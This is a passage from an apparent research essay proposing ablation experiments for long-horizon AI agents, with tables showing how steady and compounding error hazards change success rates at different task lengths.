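All of this evidence comes from watching agents fail or from changing several things at once. A better experiment would give an agent one perfect component, leave the rest alone and measure how much it improves at different task lengths. For the codebase agent, the components could be as follows:

| Perfect component | What the agent would get |
|---|---|
| Policy | An expert who carries out each step, using only the agent's notes about the goal and the current state |
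| Value estimate | The measured success rate of runs that continue from each option |
| Objective | Complete acceptance criteria, and the owner's answer to any question |
| World model | A verified record of the current state, and a trial run of any command in a copy of the system |

The expert's access has to be restricted because an engineer who could see the real files and talk to the owner would also correct the agent's world model and objective, and the researchers would credit those gains to the policy. Perfect value estimates would take the most work to provide, since the researchers would have to complete the task many times from each option.

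The components can also substitute for one another. An agent that knows exactly what the owner wants and can try out a whole plan in a copy of the system no longer needs to forecast the result. The gain from perfecting several components together therefore won't equal the sum of their separate gains, so researchers would have to test combinations as well. With four components, each either perfect or not, that means 16 versions of the agent at every task length.

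It would be a mistake to test only one length. Suppose an agent makes two kinds of fatal error. Steady errors have a hazard of 0.03 per hour throughout the task. Growing errors start with a hazard of zero, which increases by 0.002 per hour with each hour of work. The chance of success on a task of t hours is then

e^(−0.03t − 0.001t²)

| Task length | No help | Without steady errors | Without growing errors |
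|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 94% | 99.6% | 94% |
| 8 hours | 74% | 94% | 79% |
| 40 hours | 6% | 20% | 30% |

At 40 hours, removing the growing errors helps more than removing the steady ones, but a developer who tested only two-hour or eight-hour tasks would conclude that steady errors are the problem. A similar change appears between the 2024 and 2025 studies of offline reinforcement learning, although those studies differed in more than task length.

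Removing an error can raise the success rate more on longer tasks even if the error doesn't compound. Removing the steady errors, whose hazard never changes, more than triples the success rate at 40 hours. To tell whether an error compounds, researchers should compare the logarithm of the success rate with and without a perfect version of each component. For the steady errors, the difference is 0.06 at 2 hours, 0.24 at 8 and 1.2 at 40, in proportion to the length of the task. For the growing errors, it is 0.004, 0.064 and 1.6, so a task 20 times as long has 400 times the difference.
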